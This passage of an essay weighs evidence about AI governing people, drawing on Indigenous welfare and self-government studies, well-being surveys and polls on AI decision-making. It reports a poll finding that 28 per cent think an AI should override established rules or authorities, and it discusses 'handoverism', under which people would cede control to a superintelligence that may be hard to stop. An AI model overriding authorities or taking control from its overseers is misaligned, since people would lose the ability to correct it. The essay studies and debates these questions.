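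The government introduced the scheme in stages, so Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, could compare babies whose mothers were under income management during pregnancy with babies in communities that it had not yet reached. They estimate that the policy reduced average birthweight by 95 grams and raised the chance of a low birthweight by 3 percentage points. A companion study found that school attendance fell by nearly 5 per cent in the first five months, then recovered, but never rose above its original level.

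The researchers do not know why babies were smaller. According to the University of Sydney (2017), mothers did not smoke or drink more during pregnancy. The team suggested that officials may have run the scheme badly, that people may have resented being forced into it, or that it may have caused family quarrels over money. If poor administration caused the harm, a machine might avoid it, since a competent one would not leave a pregnant woman with a card that failed at the shop. Better administration would not help much if the cause was compulsion.

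The government replaced the scheme in 2010 with one that covered the whole territory and did not mention race. Bray, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern Territory*, surveyed about 1,100 people in late 2011 and a similar number two years later. Of these, 598 took part both times. They included a control group of welfare recipients from elsewhere, and examined shop sales, government records and interviews. They found no substantive evidence that the programme had changed people's behaviour or met its other main goals. Alcohol and food sales did not change, and measures of community well-being, including children's, did not improve. The programme seemed to have made many people more dependent on welfare.

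The first survey came after many participants had spent years under income management, so it could not measure the scheme's initial effects. The birthweight study covers that period better. The lack of later change is not surprising. Suppose a woman receives $600 a fortnight and spends $400 on food and rent and $200 on beer and cigarettes. If the scheme reserves $300 for essentials, she can spend that on food and rent, add $100 in cash, and still have $200 for beer and cigarettes. A rule like this restricts only people who were spending more than half their payment on forbidden things, or who can't get round it. A machine that watched every purchase could close this gap, but it would have to interfere much more.

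Nevertheless, 45.4 per cent of Indigenous people on the compulsory programme wanted to stay on it, while 41.2 per cent wanted to leave. Some said that it made managing money easier or that they liked the card, which had no bank fees. Others said that they were used to it and that staying was easier, which resembles the attachment to familiar lives in the experience-machine surveys. Bray and colleagues warn that people's opinion of a programme may not match how well it works.

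This difference between opinions and outcomes also helps to explain a long public argument about the policy. Bray later pointed out that some evaluations relied mainly on the views of participants and officials, while fewer tried to measure changes in behaviour, and that people quoted whichever results suited them. The Department of Social Services describes the 2014 results as "mixed findings" because individuals reported improvements that did not show up across communities. For example, some people said others pressed them for money less often, but they also tended to ask others for money more, and such pressure did not fall across the community.

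The scheme still affected Indigenous people disproportionately after race was removed from its rules. In December 2013, they made up 90 per cent of those under it, and only 4.9 per cent of them had obtained an exemption, compared with 36.3 per cent of non-Indigenous people. A machine that applied a neutral rule perfectly could produce the same pattern if one group found it harder to meet the conditions for an exemption. The scheme cost about 100 million Australian dollars a year, but nobody calculated whether it was worth the money because the department could not supply the necessary data.

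### Self-government and youth suicide in Canada

Canadian research looks instead at Indigenous communities that took back power. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde studied 196 First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia. The suicide rate among young Native people there was 108 per 100,000 a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, compared with 24 among all young people in the province.

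Chandler and Lalonde proposed that people take care of themselves partly because they feel connected to the person they will become. Adolescents can lose this feeling as they change, and the loss may be worse when their culture has been broken up too. To test the idea, the researchers looked for six signs that a band was rebuilding its culture and regaining control of its affairs. They compared yearly suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24:

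| Sign | Rate per 100,000 where present | Rate per 100,000 where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early claims to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with all six signs had no youth suicides during the study, while those with none had a rate of 137.5.

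Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing communities, so the large difference in rates is based on few deaths there. Over five years, the two rates amount to about two deaths in those communities and 95 elsewhere. If young people in self-governing communities had died at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 13 deaths instead of two. The difference is probably too large to be luck, although suicides can occur in clusters, which makes small numbers less reliable.

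The researchers' other well-known result, that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides, is weaker evidence. There were 97 deaths, or about one for every two bands. If the bands had all been the same size and faced the same risk, about six in ten would have had none by chance, slightly more than did. Chandler and Lalonde replied to this objection that large differences remained when they grouped the bands into 29 tribal councils. A longer record also supports their case. A member of the research team told a parliamentary committee that roughly half the bands had no youth suicides in more than twenty years of records (House of Commons of Canada, *INAN Committee Meeting*). At the earlier rate, chance alone would leave only about one band in seven without a death over twenty years, though very small bands would raise that share.

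Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, repeated the study with deaths from 1993 to 2000. All six signs again went with lower suicide rates, as did two new ones, a majority of women on the band council and local control of child services. (The same chapter states that more than 90 per cent of the earlier suicides occurred in under 10 per cent of the bands. This cannot be right if 97 deaths were spread over 85 bands.)

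Poverty was a rival explanation, so the researchers combined six rough measures of it, including unemployment and crowding. Its correlation with suicide was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Remoteness did not explain the differences either. But self-government never appeared without other signs, and only two self-governing communities had fewer than five of them, so the data cannot show what self-government does by itself. Communities that were already doing well may also have found it easier to negotiate for self-government, in which case low suicide rates and self-government would have a common cause. Chandler and Lalonde accept that the link may not be causal.

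Even if the link is causal, either culture or control could explain it. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, note that the signs may measure local administrative independence as well as culture. For instance, owning a fire engine counted towards one of a band's six signs, but it is not a traditional practice. Oster and colleagues found lower rates of diabetes in Alberta communities where more people knew their traditional language, after allowing for social and economic differences. This supports the cultural explanation, though for a different illness.

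*Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people* (Gibson, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) compared areas of Queensland. The suicide rate among young Indigenous people was 1.8 times as high in areas with low participation in cultural and community life as in other areas, and 2.7 times as high where more Indigenous people reported discrimination. Language use made no clear difference. The researchers could not easily test whether self-government was related to suicide rates, because Australian Indigenous communities have little of it.

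It matters a great deal for AI rule whether culture or community control protects people. An AI could pay for language lessons, protect ceremonies and leave festivals alone while making all the decisions. That might be enough if culture protects young people, but if they need to see their community running its own affairs, an AI could provide every cultural facility and still leave them worse off.

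### American tribes that took over their own services

Since 1975, American law has allowed tribes to take the money that the federal government would have spent on services for them, such as clinics and schools, and run those services themselves. Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, argue from many case studies that tribes seldom achieve lasting economic growth while outsiders make the main decisions. They also stress that, besides self-rule, a tribe needs capable institutions of its own, such as courts that politicians don't control.

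*Bureaucrats and Indians* (Krepps and Caves, 1994) compared tribes whose forests the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs managed with tribes that had taken over more of the work. Tribal management was associated with higher output and better timber prices. One rival explanation is that well-run tribes were the most likely to take over. Krepps and Caves emphasise incentives, since a federal forester gets the same salary whatever the logs sell for, while the tribe lives on the proceeds. An AI that really cared about the tribe's income would not have the forester's problem, so this evidence counts against distant bureaucrats more than against AI.

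The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona chose a policy that sounds more paternalist. Tribal law requires people to report suicidal behaviour on the reservation, and Apache case workers then visit the person concerned. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* credits the system with reducing suicide attempts and deaths among adolescents between 2001 and 2014, though without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the fall the system caused. The policy is surveillance for people's own good, and it seems to have been tolerable partly because the tribe imposed it on itself and sent neighbours rather than federal agents. Similarly, in the experiment on fines, supporters of a fine obeyed it more when it had been introduced by a vote.

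The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina took nearly the opposite approach to Australia's. After a casino opened on its reservation in the 1990s, the tribe began paying every member an equal share of some of the profits and let adults spend the money however they liked. Jane Costello and colleagues were already following 1,420 children in the area, and reported the results in *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (2003). Among children whose families rose out of poverty, behavioural problems fell to about the level of children who had never been poor, but anxiety and depression changed little. This suggests that more money can help poor children without a restricted card to control their parents' spending. It doesn't show that free spending works better than controlled spending, because only the Cherokee families received extra money.

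### How a machine would differ from these governments

The Australian and Canadian governments had taken land and removed children from their families long before these studies began. People who resent a new programme from such a government may be resenting its whole history. A machine ruler might not have that history, and if it governed everybody, no minority would have to carry a card that marked them out. Some of the harm in these cases may therefore not occur under a machine. This would not apply if one group built the machine and imposed it on another, as a company in California might do to the people of Sund.

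A capable AI could also treat people as individuals. Australia's first scheme assumed that anyone on welfare in certain places needed managing, because officials had no easy way to tell who did. An AI could leave a careful pensioner alone and step in only when someone was about to gamble away his rent. But it would need to know far more about both people than the Australian government did.

But these governments were easier to resist than a machine might be. Critics could campaign against the Australian scheme, and the government restored the Racial Discrimination Act when it redesigned the programme. Bands in British Columbia could claim their land through courts and negotiations, and researchers could publish results that embarrassed ministers. If one machine ran the courts, the statistics office and the welfare system, people would need another way to find out that it was harming them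 and to stop it.

The Canadian and American evidence also concerns group self-government rather than individual freedom. A band council can tax people or close a road against their wishes. If a band chose an AI to run its clinic and could dismiss it, the clinic would still be under the band's control in Chandler and Lalonde's sense. Their results therefore count against AI that a community does not control, but not against all use of AI in government.

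### Needs and well-being across countries

An AI that governed people would need some idea of what people everywhere need, which large international surveys can begin to provide. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) analyzed Gallup survey answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. They examined six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every major region, people whose needs were met tended to report better lives.

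The importance of each need depended on the kind of well-being measured. Food and shelter mattered most when people rated their lives as a whole. Positive feelings were most closely linked to social support and respect, while negative feelings were associated with a lack of basic necessities, respect or autonomy. Based on the same data, a machine that tried to raise people's overall ratings of their lives might concentrate on income and housing, while one that tried to reduce their distress would have more reason to leave them some freedom.

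Tay and Diener also found that meeting one need was associated with greater well-being whether or not people's other needs were met. Hungry people therefore also seem to benefit from respect and autonomy, which weakens the case for feeding people first and consulting them later. The finding also weakens the claim that freedom makes up for hunger. People rated their lives more highly when others in their country had their needs met, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own circumstances.

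In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer combined studies of distress, anxiety and burnout covering about 420,000 people in 63 societies. They measured autonomy by how individualist each society was. More individualist societies had better average scores, and individualism predicted those scores more consistently than wealth did. Wealth often had little further effect once the researchers accounted for individualism. They suggest that money may improve well-being mainly by giving people more choice.

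That would be an argument against letting a machine make everyone rich while taking away their choices. But individualism is an imperfect measure of autonomy. In self-determination theory, someone in a close-knit society who willingly follows her family's wishes is acting autonomously, while someone in an individualist country may have a boss who controls her whole day. Individualist countries also tend to have fairer courts and better public services, which could explain some of the difference. And a comparison between countries cannot show that a particular person would be happier with more freedom.

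Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published the first main results of the Global Flourishing Study in 2025. The study asked more than 200,000 people in 22 countries about their happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, and the researchers plan to survey the same people every year for several years. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. People in richer countries often felt more secure financially but reported less meaning in their lives. Autonomy is not one of the six areas, so an AI designed only to raise this score would have no direct incentive to protect it.

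These studies support a short list of needs that nearly everyone shares, including food, safety, company, respect and probably autonomy, but they do not support one set of weights for everybody. They also cannot show that the list is complete, because the researchers chose which needs to ask about. Translation is another problem, and people in some countries avoid the top of any scale out of modesty, which may partly explain Japan's low score. A machine could reasonably use such a list to check that nobody was hungry or alone, but it would have much less basis for telling people in Sund how much respect to give up for more water.

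### What the public says about AI rule

People can also say directly whether they want an AI to govern them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks people around the world about AI in a series of surveys called Global Dialogues. Its ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. These were some of the results:

| Question, as the project reports it | Answer | Share |
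|---|---|---|
| How would you most like community decisions handled? | An AI helps me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| | A human decides on my behalf | 8.4% |
| | An AI decides on my behalf | 3.7% |
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | Agree | 36.6% |
| Would you be comfortable with an AI representing your arguments? | Yes | 26.6% |
| Would you be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in your place? | Yes | 9.5% |
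| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it set a criminal sentence? | Never | 70.6% |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | Never | 65.8% |

About ten times as many people think an AI could make better decisions than their politicians as want an AI to decide for them. Many people seem to accept Estlund's distinction between knowing best and being in charge. One of the most widely shared reasons in the survey was that humans should decide because they have to live with the results. However, the two questions also differ in other ways. People tend to agree with a statement more readily than they pick one option from several, and someone who prefers an AI to her representative might still prefer to decide for herself.

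The figure for human deciders is also low, so the 3.7 per cent partly reflects a dislike of handing decisions to anybody. When the project described a more practical choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly applied existing rules, 33.0 per cent preferred the AI. Many people may therefore accept an AI that settles a parking dispute but object to one that writes the rules. Alexander's Parliament of Angels would have a more mixed reception. About a quarter of people would let an AI present their arguments for them, but only 13.5 per cent would base new rules on common ground identified by AI.

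People did want help, and 77.2 per cent said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them likelier to join in. Nearly half said a main barrier to having a say was that their view would not change anything. If they were right, a better report would not solve that problem.

These participants do not represent the world's population. They came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent were under 35. They were more urban and more used to digital technology than most people. Such a group is probably friendlier to AI than the general public, which makes the 3.7 per cent figure more striking. However, it may also include more people who have seen chatbots make mistakes.

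Earlier rounds produced similar answers on AI and politicians. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in 2025, nearly 38 per cent of the 1,052 participants, who came from 68 countries, thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* puts the figure at 37 per cent, and adds that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. But the Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent as the share who believed AI could make better decisions. The lower figure is safer for that question because several reports and the 2026 round agree on it. *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28 per cent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

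Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9 per cent of people distrusted AI companies, while only 15.5 per cent distrusted AI chatbots. Some people apparently like the assistant but are wary of the company that can change it overnight. Survey questions about rule by AI should therefore specify who would own the AI, but the questions above do not.

Other surveys mostly ask about less drastic uses of AI, which people can support without wanting AI to govern them. BCG, a consultancy that advises governments, found in 2026 that nearly two-thirds of people want human oversight in digital public services, and that people who were less satisfied with those services tended to think their government was adopting AI too slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* presents Ipsos polling from 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who thought AI products do more good than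 harm rose between 2022 and 2025.

### Teslo's estimate of support among insiders

Teslo thinks support for a handover is far more common among people who work on AI safety. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs hold "some version" of handoverism, with a higher share among those in core roles at the labs. Teslo's estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, and the people who talk to a newcomer about the future of humanity may not be typical of their profession.

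"Some version" is also broad enough to include both someone who wants robot soldiers to defend elections and someone who wants a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. It may also include people who expect a handover but don't want one, and it would be a mistake to count them as supporters. One AI developer told Teslo that a handover was not his preferred outcome. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, Teslo later told the *New York Times* that some people in San Francisco wish an outside force would stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

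Public statements are no better as a measure of support for a handover. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the idea and denied that there is a silent consensus for it. He may well be right about his colleagues, but people who did favour a handover would have good reason not to say so when the idea is this unpopular. An anonymous survey could avoid this problem.

Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for insiders can't be soundly compared with the survey figures for the public, because nobody has put the same question to both groups. The public was answering a question about community decisions, probably with today's chatbots in mind, while the insiders were discussing a future superintelligence that shares human values. Insiders seem about ten times as keen as the public if we use the 3.7 per cent who want an AI to decide for them, but the gap disappears if we use the 36.6 per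 cent who think AI could decide better than their representatives. A difference in numbers would also understate the insiders' influence, since some of them are building the systems and most of the public will never be asked.
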